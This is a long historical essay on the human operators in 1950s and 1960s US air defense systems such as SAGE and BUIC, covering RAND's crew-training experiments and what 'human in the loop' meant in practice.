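# Human Operators in Automated Command and Control Systems of the 1960s, and the Problem of Keeping a Person Effectively in the Loop

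## Why air defense was automated and what was left to people

Between the early 1950s and the end of the 1960s, the United States Air Force put digital computers between its radars and its weapons. The computers took over much of the calculating and record-keeping that airmen had done by hand, while the airmen watched the displays at consoles and kept certain decisions for themselves. The best known of these systems was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which began operating in 1958 to defend North America against bombers. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, counts nearly two dozen such systems that the Air Force started developing in the late 1950s. If a machine gathers the evidence, sorts it and proposes what to do, its operator can end up approving actions without really controlling them. Officers faced a version of this problem at a missile-warning radar in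 1960, and Patriot missile crews faced it again in 2003.

The Air Force called these arrangements command and control systems. A command and control system includes the people, computers, displays and communications through which a commander learns what is happening and directs forces. *Command and Control for Missiles and Space* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960) quoted a narrower official definition, which covered mainly the electronic equipment that collects, transmits, processes and displays data for decisions. General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, explained the need for such equipment: "Without communications, all I command is my desk." The same article warned against calling computers electronic brains. A computer might lay out several choices, but the commander chose among them.

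In a working air defense center, the commander sat among dozens of operators, who worked at consoles or radar screens. By the time a choice reached him, they had already determined most of his options.

### One radar return, from detection to interception

Keesler Technical Training Center's *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a textbook for Air Force students, describes the steps for handling an aircraft in the manual system used before computers.

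A rotating radar antenna sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. An aircraft's echo appears as a spot on a screen, called the scope, at a position that matches the aircraft's distance and direction. A single spot might not be an aircraft, since weather and high ground also return echoes, so the operator detected aircraft by looking for spots that moved. A jet bomber flying at 480 knots shifts by 1.6 nautical miles between sweeps of an antenna that turns five times a minute.

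The operator then called out the aircraft's range and azimuth (compass direction) to a plotter, who marked the position on a large vertical board. The plotter added a mark with each further call. The line of marks for each aircraft, called its track, showed its course and speed.

Staff then tried to identify the aircraft by comparing its track with the flight plans on file. If a plan matched, the aircraft was probably friendly. If none matched, it was unknown but not necessarily hostile, because an airliner well off its schedule might match no plan either. Sometimes the only way to identify the aircraft was to send a fighter to look.

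The people at the radar site worked in a Direction Center. A higher headquarters, the Control Center, was responsible for several sites and decided whether to send an interceptor, a step called weapon assignment. It then gave the order to launch, known as the scramble order. The Direction Center gave the target to an interceptor controller, who had his own scope, got the target's height from another operator and guided the pilot toward it by radio. Throughout, other airmen passed the tracks by voice to neighboring centers and to headquarters, which the Air Force called telling.

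Air defense followed the same sequence after computers were introduced: detection, tracking, identification, weapon assignment and engagement. In BUIC III, a computerized backup for SAGE, the weapons staff committed interceptors or missiles against tracks already labeled "hostile". The person who applied that label had therefore made much of the decision before the weapons staff acted.

### Too many aircraft, too little time

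The manual system could work only as fast as people could speak. If fifty aircraft approached at once and each needed a new position every minute, people would have to call out, hear and mark a position every 1.2 seconds, without a mistake, for as long as the raid lasted. A jet bomber covers eight nautical miles in a minute, so a mark that is one minute old is wrong by that distance, and the error grows while people relay the position to the next center.

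Air Force tests at the time showed that voice telling and hand plotting could not have kept the air picture accurate and current in a large attack, according to Keesler Technical Training Center. The Air Force also brought back the wartime Ground Observer Corps in 1951 to cover gaps between radars, and people plotted those sightings by hand too. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959) called the old system completely inadequate against faster aircraft and the coming missiles. IBM was selling the replacement, but the arithmetic supports this claim.

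Warning times can be roughly estimated from speed and distance. A radar that detected a high-flying aircraft 200 nautical miles out gave about an hour's warning of a Second World War bomber flying at 200 knots, and about 25 minutes' warning of a jet. Every step from detection to interception, including the fighter's climb, had to fit into that time. A line of radars along the Arctic coast, some 1,200 nautical miles north of the US border, added about two and a half hours of warning against a jet. An intercontinental missile took roughly half an hour from launch to impact, and a radar in the far north could give perhaps fifteen minutes' warning.

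Nobody found out how bad manual air defense was in practice, because no attack came. McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, the Air Defense Command's own history, records claims from late 1950 that the system then under construction would stop no more than 5 to 30 percent of a bomber force. In 1952, scientists meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated that existing and planned defenses could stop 20 percent at best, and that a concentrated effort might raise this to 60 to 70 percent. But General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, told Congress in March 1953 that a defense that stopped 25 percent was highly capable, and pointed out that the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 percent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain.

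Vandenberg's comparison looks weak. Losses of a few percent can end a campaign of many raids, because the attacker runs out of crews and morale. But an atomic attack might need only one raid, and three quarters of the bombers would have got through. The scientists' figures aren't good evidence about the plotting boards either. A kill rate combines the effects of late plots, radar gaps, slow fighters and poor missiles, so it can't show how much a computer would help.

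The British Comprehensive Display System offered a less drastic remedy, using electronics to give the existing controllers more information. Project Charles, the 1951 MIT study that recommended computers, rejected it as old technology suited only to one radar or a tight group of them. General Benjamin Chidlaw, who ran the Air Defense Command, thought MIT's highly automated system was too far in the future, and in October 1952 he backed a University of Michigan plan to extend the British system electronically from site to site. The Air Force eventually chose MIT's system. By McMullen's account, the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 ended the remaining opposition to automation inside the Eisenhower administration.

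Volmar goes further, arguing that SAGE and its relatives emerged from solutions and problems that arose separately and were later matched. In his view, the resulting systems made sense to each organization that used them but never together provided a defense against nuclear war. One can accept much of this and still think the overload was real. It was a strong reason to stop plotting by hand, but a weaker reason to build a large central computer in every sector.

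SAGE could direct weapons against aircraft but had none to use against ballistic missiles, and many of its centers stood near bomber bases that the Soviet Union would probably hit first. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* dates full operation to 1963, by which time the main threat had moved from aircraft to missiles. The Air Force had planned 46 direction centers in 1955; Volmar counts 22 that it built, five of which had closed by the time the Canadian site opened in 1963. In 1961 the Air Force adopted a backup system, BUIC, in case missiles destroyed the SAGE centers. Its first version consisted of 27 manual centers that used plotting boards instead of computers.

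### Who built the systems

Several organizations recur in this history. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute in California that worked largely for the Air Force, studied how air defense crews performed. MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to carry out the Project Charles recommendations, and the laboratory designed SAGE. The System Development Corporation began as a division of RAND and helped Lincoln write the SAGE computer program. MITRE was a nonprofit company with a core of former Lincoln staff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, MIT sponsored it because the institute was willing to do research but did not think managing systems was its job. The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division managed the development and purchase of command and control systems from 1961. It grew out of two offices that the Air Force had set up in 1960 at Hanscom Field in Massachusetts.

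### In the loop, on the loop, semi-automatic

The "loop" in "human in the loop" was originally a feedback loop, in which a device compares what a machine is doing with what it should be doing and uses the difference, called the error, to correct it. A thermostat works this way, and so does a pilot holding a heading. Engineers in the 1960s tried to describe the pilot with the same equations they used for the rest of the aircraft.

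Smith (1967) titled one volume of the NASA series *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* "Man in the Loop". Smith models the human operator as a component with a gain (how strongly he responds to an error), a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and a lag for the muscles. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the phrase to a 1965 NASA report by M. J. Pedelty, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Control engineers of the period, at least, therefore used "in the loop" to mean that part of the signal path ran through a person. The phrase did not imply that the person had given permission for anything.

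Today, a person is "in the loop" when the system cannot complete an action without that person's decision, "on the loop" when the system acts by itself unless the person stops it, and "out of the loop" when it acts with no human input. "On the loop" is a later term, from the era of drones and autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch defined all three terms for weapons in 2012, and DiNapoli quotes a general who commanded North American air defense telling the Senate in 2020 that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop.

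People still define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use "in the loop" for a user who can start or stop the automation at will, and "on the loop" for one who controls only its planning. By the Human Rights Watch definitions, a person who can only stop the machine is on the loop. DiNapoli makes the more basic objection that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the device on, but on the loop if it covers only the distance to the car in front. He also objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no standard for how good the human involvement has to be, so it covers even a bored clerk who presses "approve" all day.

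In the 1950s and 1960s, "semi-automatic" was the ordinary word for a system in which computers processed the data while people kept certain decisions. Its opposite was "manual". The word describes a whole system, whereas "in", "on" and "out of the loop" describe a person's place in a single action. A semi-automatic center could leave people out of the loop when converting radar signals and keep them in it when launching a fighter.

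In *Sage*, the SAGE designers Everett, Zraket and Bennington gave reasons for keeping "the man in the system." People recognized some patterns faster than the computers of the day, and they could pass on information by phone or radio. Most important, in the designers' view, the system needed people for tactical judgments such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons.

### Watching, judging and having the authority

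That list of reasons combines several different jobs. Watching a display means noticing that something has appeared or changed. Judging means working out what it is and whether the display shows it correctly. Authority is the right to make a choice that binds the system, and a person can have it without watching or judging.

In the BUIC III control rooms, surveillance operators watched the radar picture and maintained the tracks, identification operators identified them, and weapons directors worked at other consoles under a senior director. The Battle Commander, who was responsible for the whole operation, sat at a table beside the senior director and had no console of his own, although Keesler Technical Training Center notes that he could share his neighbor's. This system did have a human in the loop, but that description doesn't specify which human, or what that human could see.

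A more useful test asks whether a person was effectively in the loop, meaning able to change the outcome for good reasons. It comes down to four questions:

- What could the person see? A raw radar echo and a computer's symbol for "hostile" are very different evidence.
- How much time was there between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which a decision could matter?
- Could the person judge the machine's output, from training, experience or some independent source?
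- Did the person have the authority to change the outcome, and the physical means to do it?

These questions are this reference's own working test; the Air Force of the 1960s had no such checklist. A single "no" fails the test, because an hour to think does not help an officer whose only information is wrong.

Parts of the test resemble conditions that Smith set out at the time. He wrote that a pilot in command needs enough information to exercise judgment and adequate means to interrupt the automatic controls. He added that a pilot who may have to take over must already be actively monitoring. An operator can need 15 to 30 seconds to adjust to the behavior of what he is controlling, and in an emergency that delay can be fatal. Smith concluded that the pilot might as well be made an essential part of the loop, but admitted that people would then do work that automatic equipment could have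 done efficiently.

The interceptor controller in the manual system does fairly well on most of these questions. He saw the echoes on his own scope, had the training to read them, and could ask the pilot what was out there. Another center ordered the launch, but he directed the fighter once it was airborne. He had little time and little reliable information about anything beyond his own radar, and in a mass raid he would have run out of both. The computer was expected to provide them. Everett and colleagues considered its ability to summarize and filter data for each operator one of its major advantages, but this filtering also meant that a program now determined much of what each operator saw.

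## The RAND air-defense crew experiments, 1952 to 1954

In a manual direction center, people chose which echoes to call out, which tracks to keep plotting, and which to drop when the board got crowded. Between 1952 and 1954, a small group at the RAND Corporation put four crews through simulated air traffic and raids to find out whether a crew could get better at this. By RAND's account, the crews got much better, and the Air Force then bought the training method for its radar stations across the country. The experimenters also concluded that designers should leave crews free to change how they work, a much broader claim than results from four crews could support.

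### A radar station behind a billiard hall

John Kennedy, a psychologist who advised RAND, suggested in August 1950 that it study how people behave in what he called man-machine systems. RAND set up the Systems Research Laboratory in May 1951. *The Story of SDD*, an internal RAND history (Marzocco, 1956), lists a staff of four by that October: the psychologists Kennedy, William Biel and Robert Chapman, and the mathematician Allen Newell. They chose to study air defense partly because RAND's electronics engineers were already interested in it. According to *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), the laboratory was at the back of the Santa Monica Billiard Room. Baum was a long-time employee of the System Development Corporation, the company that grew out of this work, so his praise for the company needs some discounting.

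Analysts of the time accounted for people crudely. They predicted how effective a system should be and then reduced the prediction by what Chapman (1957), in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, called a "degradation factor." This treated the crew as a fixed loss. Kennedy's group suspected that a crew could also compensate for weaknesses elsewhere in the system, so Chapman (1952), in *The Systems Research Laboratory and Its Program*, emphasized the men and their organization.

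The RAND researchers based their hypothesis on the feedback loop from control engineering. They expected that a crew committed to the system's purpose, if told after each raid how far it had fallen short, would use the shortfall as an error signal and keep changing its procedures until the shortfall shrank.

To test this in a station they could control, the RAND researchers built a close copy of the direction center at Tacoma, Washington, and partial copies of three early-warning stations. The radar scopes were boxes lit from behind. Every thirty seconds a new sheet of printer paper moved into place, with aircraft marked on it as patterns of 1s and 8s. A 100-minute period with eight radars used 1,600 of these sheets, along with eighty timed teletype messages and many maps, lists and scripts. A real antenna turning five times a minute would have refreshed the scope every twelve seconds, so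 the laboratory crews got less frequent updates than crews in the field.

Newell (1955), in *Description of the Air-Defense Experiments II*, discussed the need for a simulated environment that suited the crew's task and gave the experimenters enough control to collect useful data. RAND computed the traffic in advance on IBM machines. Chapman thought this acceptable because the crew's actions did little to change the problem it faced. When an interceptor reached a bomber, the laboratory staff worked out the fight by hand. The experiments ran in real time, with one man in the laboratory for each man in a real station.

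### Four crews

The dates and crews below come from Marzocco's history, except the size of the Cogwheel crew, which comes from RAND's *Cogwheel* (1955), a description of a film about that run.

| Run | Dates | Crew | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | February 4 to June 8, 1952 | 28 college students | To study how a complex organization behaves |
| Cowboy | January and February 1953; eight hours a day for about five weeks | Air Force crew from the Western Air Defense Force | To repeat Casey with a military crew and a larger simulated network |
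| Cobra | February 1954; five weeks | Military crew | To train RAND's enlarged staff |
| Cogwheel | From June 17, 1954; two weeks | 40 Air Force men | To teach system training to officers of the 27th Air Division |

In 1957 Chapman said that each of the four experiments involved about forty men and lasted six weeks. That description roughly fits the middle two experiments, but it can't be right for Casey, which had 28 students and lasted four months, or for Cogwheel, which lasted two weeks. Marzocco's figures are better because he was writing a chronology, while Chapman was giving a conference talk.

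The dates also affect how much weight the series deserves as evidence. In August 1953, six months before Cobra began, RAND signed a contract to turn the method into a field program, so only Casey and Cowboy came before RAND and the Air Force had committed to it. Cobra and Cogwheel may well have produced useful data, but their main purpose was to teach people a method that RAND had already agreed to supply.

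The surprising result came from Casey. The students knew nothing about air defense when they started, but according to Baum they handled the air defense problem however difficult the experimenters made it. He adds that they outdid the professional crews the experimenters had watched in the field. The comparison is loose, because the professionals were not working the same problems, but the Air Defense Command was impressed enough to lend officers and airmen for a second run.

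For Cowboy, RAND added a simulated neighboring direction center and the control center above both, and periodically raised the difficulty. The military crew learned to cope with problems that Marzocco says would have been impossible without such training. In 1957 Chapman said that, across all the experiments, the load a crew could carry increased "several fold". He gave no figure for any one crew and didn't say how he measured load. Presumably he meant the traffic a crew could handle before its defense started to fail.

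The crews took the simulated attacks seriously. In *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, Chapman, Kennedy and colleagues (1959) reported that men stood up during attacks and had bad dreams about bombers getting through with no interceptor available. One officer slipped off a dais during an attack, broke his leg, and came back the next day in a cast. The experimenters didn't find out about the injury for about ten minutes, because the crew's work continued without interruption.

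### Learning what to ignore

A crew can handle only a little more load by working faster when one person has to say each position aloud and another has to record it by hand. Chapman thought the crews handled more load because they learned to tell important information from unimportant information and found shortcuts in processing it.

Suppose that forty of the fifty aircraft in the earlier example are airliners whose tracks match their flight plans, and the crew updates those every five minutes instead of every minute. The airliners then need eight reports a minute and the other ten aircraft still need ten, so the total falls from fifty reports a minute to eighteen, or one every 3.3 seconds. If the crew can really manage fifty reports a minute, it could follow nearly 140 aircraft in the same mix, almost three times as many, without anyone talking faster. These proportions are only an illustration.

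The shortcut makes the positions on the board less accurate. An airliner flying at 240 knots covers 20 nautical miles in five minutes, so its mark can be wrong by that much. This hardly matters for an airliner, but a jet bomber that happens to match another aircraft's flight plan would also get less of the crew's attention, and its mark could be wrong by as much as 40 nautical miles.

A crew therefore has to find out which of its shortcuts are safe, and the feedback helped it do this. RAND's film shows the routine with the Cogwheel crew. After a session, the experimenters gave the crew training reports showing its mistakes. The crew then discussed the session and worked out changes to its own procedures, which it could try in the next session. Baum adds that the experimenters discussed the performance of the whole crew and avoided criticizing individuals. That seems sensible, since a missed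 bomber might involve a teller, a plotter and an identification officer who had each done something reasonable.

In the laboratory, the experimenters knew what every track was and could show the crew a raid that it had missed. No bombers came during an ordinary watch at a real station, so a crew that habitually ignored certain tracks would never have learned there that the habit was dangerous.

Chapman credited the improvement to "practice, under realistic conditions, and knowledge of results." He probably identified the right factors, but the experiments don't show how much each contributed, because the crews got practice and feedback together, on progressively harder problems. A crew that practiced for five weeks with no reports or discussions might have discovered most of the same shortcuts.

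### The crew as an organism

The experimenters thought they had found more than a training method. In their 1959 paper, Chapman and colleagues called the "organism analogy" a key notion for explaining how the four crews behaved. A machine does what its designer arranged, whereas an organism has needs and changes its behavior when it notices it isn't meeting them. On this view, a crew is more like one organism than like forty parts, because it can redistribute its work and drop a useless step. RAND's description of the Cogwheel film has the same idea in plainer words, that the crew was both a group running a station and an organization learning to run it better.

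From this Chapman and colleagues concluded that complex systems could reach the desired performance only if people designed and managed them for operational flexibility. Two years earlier, Chapman had pointed out that designers don't know what situations their system will meet or what new equipment it will have to absorb, and often don't even know the right response to a given piece of information. A designer who fixes every procedure in advance in effect claims to know all of this. Chapman argued that operators can perform effectively in situations far too complicated for analysts to solve on paper, so restricting them would waste that ability.

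A crew might have full authority to launch a fighter and still fail because it has to plot fifty aircraft in the prescribed way. The laboratory crews could change the procedure, and doing so gave them more time for the tracks that mattered.

But "only" is too strong, because the experimenters didn't compare their four adaptable crews with others that trained just as hard under a good set of fixed procedures. Without that comparison, the crews' improvement doesn't show that flexibility was necessary. Chapman said in 1957 that the generality and validity of the group's model remained to be evaluated.

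Flexibility also caused trouble between stations, because the neighboring centers and the headquarters that received a crew's tracks needed to know what the tracks meant. If one crew saves effort by updating airliners only every five minutes, without telling anyone, and the next center assumes that every mark is current, the shortcut will mislead the second crew. Likewise, a commander can't allow for information that his crew has dropped unless somebody tells him. Some procedures have to stay fixed, or at least change everywhere at once, but a laboratory with one live crew and a simulated neighbor was poorly suited to finding out which ones.

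### Doubts about the laboratory

The experiments covered only four crews. Because the improvement was in the crew as a whole, forty men training together for five weeks count as one case of learning. None of the runs compared a crew that received the training reports with a similar crew that did not. RAND also changed the people, the schedule and the simulated network between Casey and Cowboy.

*Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's study of the RAND work based partly on archival documents, also describes psychologists who struggled to keep their distance from the system they were studying. *Simulating Systems Expertise* argues that the simulation needed their constant intervention, and that they gained practical experience of simulating air defense but little theoretical understanding of how best to organize people and machines. That fits what the participants wrote. Marzocco traced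 the Casey crew's outstanding performance to innovations introduced during its training, and Chapman and colleagues presented their 1959 paper as the story of a search, including mistakes and changes of method.

The experimenters changed the reports, the problems and the instructions as they learned. This was a respectable way to explore a new subject, and they were candid about it, but it makes the result harder to interpret because some of what looks like the crew adapting may be the experimenters adapting. The crews also knew that important people were watching. Fourteen officers from Air Defense Command headquarters, including its vice-commander, came to see parts of Cowboy.

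The practice problems may also have helped the crews. The laboratory drew its exercises from a library of computed tracks, and a crew that works on such problems every day can learn the habits of the people who write them. It might learn where raids usually start, for example, or that a quiet half hour means an attack is coming. Those patterns would not necessarily have held against a real enemy. The crews also expected attacks, which is very different from standing watch for months while nothing happens.

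Still, it's reasonable to believe that practice with feedback taught these crews to handle much more traffic. The gains were large, they appeared with both students and airmen, and the explanation fits how a manual station worked. It's less clear whether the lesson carries over to computerized stations, because the crews worked without a computer. The Casey and Cowboy crews did their own sorting, so they could see what they were leaving out and reconsider it after a bad session. An operator whose picture comes from a program can do this only if he has a way to question or change what the program leaves out.

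### The System Training Program

RAND briefed the Air Defense Command on Cowboy in March 1953, and by May a joint study group had recommended a System Training Program for real crews at their own stations. The group wanted realistic simulation, training for whole teams and immediate feedback to every member. Air Force headquarters in Washington was interested but asked for a thorough test in one air division first. A contract that August gave RAND $1.2 million and fourteen months to develop the program and install it in the 27th Air Division, which covered southern California.

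Paper scopes were inadequate for this, so RAND's engineers designed a device that read spots from 70-millimeter film and turned them into signals for the station's real radar scopes. To make the film, staff assembled a library of flight paths and chose flights from it for a two-hour problem. An IBM 701 computer then calculated where each blip should appear on every radar, so that an aircraft flying from one station's area to the next showed up correctly on both. A second device simulated the station's own fighters. One flaw, according to Baum, was that the film device couldn't erase a bomber after the crew had shot it down.

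A reporting team at each site monitored the exercise. By 1956 each division in the program received two new problems a month, which RAND tailored to the division's needs and local conditions. The program repeated the laboratory routine on a national scale. It gave crews regular practice against large attacks, with someone present who knew the right answers, which peacetime duty couldn't provide.

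The official evidence that the training worked is thinner than the program's growth would suggest. In an operational suitability test that began in August 1954, the Air Force found the film device and the computed materials unsuitable unless RAND made certain changes. They passed a second test in August 1955. As Marzocco describes them, the tests mainly assessed whether the equipment and materials were fit for service, so passing didn't show that crews had become better at stopping bombers.

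Marzocco insists that the program itself was clearly working even in 1954. He cites four generals who saw it in the field and recognized its importance. They knew air defense, so their opinion carries some weight, but they were judging only by what they saw, and one of them, General Frederick Smith, had backed the idea since Cowboy. The timing also raises doubts. The Air Defense Command asked RAND to start planning for 150 sites in January 1954, before the program was running anywhere. The Air Force approved the expansion that October, two months after the first suitability test began and ten months before the equipment passed the second one.

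A proper evaluation would have sent real bombers unannounced against stations with and without the program and compared how many got through. It would also have retested the crews some months later, because the Air Force constantly reassigned crew members. By Marzocco's account, neither suitability test did anything like this. The laboratory runs, despite their weaknesses, therefore remain the best evidence that the training improved performance.

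Baum also argues that the program was cheap, repeating an estimate that a year of it across the continent cost less than one live exercise with fifteen aircraft and seven sites. That is hard to believe if the estimate covers the whole cost. By 1959 the System Development Corporation's Human Factors Department had 500 people, and most of its work was system training. Even at the $350 a month that the company paid its least experienced programmers, their salaries would have come to $2.1 million a year. The estimate may leave out the cost of preparing the exercises. Still, simulation had an advantage over live flying, because no air force could send hundreds of bombers at its own radars every month.

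On the night of June 8, 1960, the North American Air Defense Command staged an exercise called Desk Top III, in which about 15,000 officers and men fought off a simulated attack by missiles and hundreds of bombers without any aircraft leaving the ground. By then the program had reached 150 manual radar sites, and the company was installing a version of it in the new SAGE centers. In that version, staff could load the raid into the computer directly from magnetic tape, without film, and the crews practiced on the picture the computer produced.

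## The SAGE direction center: what the computer did and what people decided

Radar stations sent their returns to a SAGE direction center over telephone lines as digital pulses, and a computer assembled them into the air picture that everyone in the building worked from. Nobody called out positions or marked them on a board, so speech no longer limited the flow of information. People still sorted out the tracks that the program couldn't handle, decided what an unknown aircraft was, and chose whether to attack it.

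The computer was IBM's AN/FSQ-7, which filled the second floor of a concrete blockhouse. Everett and colleagues reported that it had almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and ran an air defense program of 75,000 instructions. Each center had two identical machines, so one could take over if the other failed. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in the center, most of them at consoles on the fourth floor, with separate rooms for air surveillance, identification, weapons control and command.

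A console had a 19-inch screen that showed a map of all or part of the sector, with symbols for the aircraft. The computer redrew it every two and a half seconds. Some symbols always appeared, and the operator could call up others, including radar data. The program could also force an urgent display onto his screen. A second, four-inch screen showed text such as the weather at the air bases. The operator entered instructions with buttons and selected symbols with a light gun, a pistol-shaped light sensor. When he aimed it at a symbol and pulled the trigger, the sensor detected the flash as the computer drew that symbol, and the computer identified the symbol by the timing of the flash.

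### Following one aircraft through the center

Suppose an aircraft approaches from the Atlantic toward the Boston sector, which stretched from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles out to sea. Several radars may pick it up. The computer converts their reports to positions on one map and stores the aircraft's position and velocity, which it can use to predict where the next return should appear. In the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a public talk by two SAGE engineers and a historian, SAGE programmer James Wong recalled that the program ran on a 15-second cycle matched to the radar sweep. A bomber at 480 knots moves two nautical miles in that time. If a return appears near the predicted position, the track can continue without anyone intervening.

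Tracking became difficult when no radar return appeared for an aircraft, or when two did. The aircraft might have dropped below radar coverage or crossed another aircraft's path, or weather might have produced its own echoes. Tracking operators watched the sector's traffic and passed unidentified tracks to the identification room. During an exercise in October 1961, controllers at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey pointed a light gun at each blip and squeezed the trigger to mark it P, for pending, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*. The operators therefore created some of the data that everyone after them relied on. The display included a letter for tracking quality (G for good), but it didn't show an officer in another room why a track was doubtful.

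Identification came next, and IBM lists three methods. Some aircraft carried a Mark X transponder, a radio device that answered a radar signal with an identifying code. Aircraft entering coastal areas had to use designated corridors, give prearranged check words and fly check maneuvers. The third method was the old comparison with flight plans, which the computer now did continuously. It counted how often an aircraft strayed from its assigned course and notified the staff each time.

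At McGuire, the P changed to F for friendly or K for "faker", the exercise term for an enemy. In peacetime, if an aircraft strayed beyond the allowance for weather and pilot error, the staff tried to reach it by radio, and if that failed they sent a fighter to inspect it. The computer made finding unexpected aircraft much faster, but people still had to judge whether one was a bomber or a lost airliner, often with little more information than in the manual system.

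Once the identification staff had declared the track hostile, it went to the weapons room. In the Air Force film shown at the 1998 talk, an alarm sounds, and the Senior Director and Senior Weapons Director assess the threat and assign the track to a Weapons Director, who decides to send interceptors. The computer helped him decide by counting the weapons already committed, showing what each base had available, and calculating possible interception points. The Control Center above him limited his options by allocating weapons among the sectors and setting their alert status.

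The commander's view of the air situation was less current than his subordinates'. According to SMECC's *SAGE A/N FSQ-7*, a museum page on the computer, the command post consoles lacked the large situation display. During an alert, a camera photographed a display, and the staff developed the film and projected it on a central screen. The projected image was up to a minute old, a delay that matters less for allocating forces than for steering a fighter.

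The accounts differ slightly on who released the weapon. In the film, fighters are already on their way when the Weapons Director hands the interception to an Intercept Director. Les Earnest, an engineer who helped design the Intercept Director's console, told the Computer Museum History Center audience that the Weapons Director designated the target and the Intercept Director then launched the fighter or missile. Either way, two officers took part and the computer could not launch by itself. Paul Edwards, the historian on the panel, said the designers had contemplated automatic launch, but he didn't say how seriously or who decided against it.

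After launch, the computer did more of the work. It calculated the headings, speeds and altitudes that would bring the fighter to its target. At first, controllers read these to the pilot by radio. Later, a data link sent them directly to a small display in the cockpit while the Intercept Director supervised. People were therefore in the loop when a weapon was released and mostly on the loop, supervising, while the computer guided it. In the last stage, the pilot locked on to the target and fired.

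The Bomarc was an unpiloted long-range antiaircraft missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. It took off vertically under rocket power, then switched to ramjet power. The direction center's computer guided it at high altitude toward the bomber, then commanded the missile's radar to start searching below. If the radar found the target, the missile dived on it. In August 1958, a SAGE computer at Kingston, New York, guided a Bomarc launched from Cape Canaveral to a successful interception. The pilot of a manned fighter could still discover a mistaken identification by seeing that the target was an airliner. Because the Bomarc had no pilot to make that check, the people in the center had to identify the target correctly before launching the missile.

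### Why some of the work stayed with people

Air defense authorities wanted a "rapid, accurate, automatic system," in IBM's words, and early tests encouraged them. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir by one of the system's engineers, dates the first live automatic interception, which used an experimental MIT computer, to April 1951. By the end of 1953, an experimental system on Cape Cod had tracked 48 aircraft. Tracking aircraft in a test area is presumably much easier than tracking bombers that are trying to avoid detection.

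Some jobs stayed manual for practical reasons. Everett and colleagues explain that the designers used voice telephone where automatic transmission was unnecessary, too expensive or not feasible. If information that came by phone had to go into the computer, someone punched it onto cards or typed it at a console. Even at the Control Center, which had its own large computer, staff plotted distant early-warning information by hand.

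The harder problem was bad radar data. Weather and high ground produce unwanted echoes, called clutter. An attacker can add to them by dropping chaff, clouds of metal-coated filaments that reflect radar, or can use jamming, which hides echoes in radio noise. A person can sometimes pick out a moving aircraft among stationary echoes when a program can't, but heavy enough jamming hides the aircraft from the person too.

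The defenses had already failed in this way before SAGE opened. In October 1956 and January 1957, Strategic Air Command bombers flew through them using new jammers and chaff, completely jamming radars and almost eliminating interceptions under close ground control. A 1963 North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) history of its measures against jamming describes these flights. The results apply to the system before SAGE, but SAGE used many of the same radars.

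Tests from August to October 1958 showed that modified radars could resist jamming. The Air Force was slow to fit the modifications, partly because it lacked money and partly because engineers had to make sure they worked with SAGE. By the end of 1962 it had modified only 25 of a planned 135 height-finding radars. It had installed none of the 124 improved sets planned for the small gap-filler stations, which covered low altitudes between the main radars. NORAD still listed its limited ability to fight bombers under heavy jamming among its major deficiencies.

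In his first week at Lincoln Laboratory, Earnest asked a radar specialist what the system did if an enemy jammed it. "Well, we shut down," the man replied. Earnest told this as a joke four decades later, so it isn't enough to establish how SAGE crews dealt with jamming. But he may well have been right that the designers treated jamming as a secondary problem. By NORAD's account, the Air Force gave protection against jamming fairly low priority until the mid-1950s, and manufacturers usually added it to radars after designing them.

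Computer failures caused less trouble than one might expect from a machine with so many vacuum tubes. The Computer History Museum gives the computer's uptime as more than 99.97 percent, or less than about 2.6 hours of downtime a year. Edwards put the downtime at between one and ten hours a year. Wong remembered 98 percent uptime for "the system," or about a week of downtime a year, but he probably meant more than the computer. When a computer failed, someone usually started the switch to the second computer by hand, and if both failed, neighboring centers expanded their coverage. These figures measure only how often the equipment was running, and a running computer could still display a useless picture during a jamming attack.

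Faults in the Bomarc could bypass the requirement for human approval. Its launch sites had a test mode in which staff could send simulated firing commands to check the electronics. Earnest recalled his team discovering that if someone sent the test commands and then turned the switch from "test" to "operate" without resetting each missile, all the missiles would rise into firing position and launch. Boeing, which made the missile, quickly fixed the problem.

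Earnest's team found another fault while certifying the Bomarc for nuclear warheads, which required proof that no one person could launch it. Each site had a main telephone line and a backup. If both went bad, the receiving equipment amplified the line noise into a stream of random bits, which would probably contain a firing command within a little over two minutes. A launch also required valid values for direction, speed and altitude within a limited time, and random bits were extremely unlikely to supply them. The missile would instead rise into firing position and then abort. Earnest said that this happened outside Washington two weeks after he published the analysis.

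If he remembered correctly, the missile began its firing sequence without any officer's authorization. The two-officer rule controlled what people could do at the consoles, but it couldn't prevent a line fault from reproducing part of their command. The message format and the engineers who checked it protected against an actual launch.

### What an operator could override

According to the SAGE Programming Agency (1970), the Air Force unit that maintained the software, the operations staff used switches to control whether functions ran automatically or semi-automatically, and could also modify the automatic features. Operators could request displays that the program had not put on their screens. Officers in the weapons room decided whether to attack a track and with what, and controllers could guide fighters by voice instead of the data link.

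The program also checked what the operator pressed. It rejected any combination it was not written to accept, and the small screen could show him why. This was a sensible protection against slips in a busy room. But the program would presumably also reject a valid instruction that the programmers hadn't anticipated, and an explanation on the screen would not help him carry it out.

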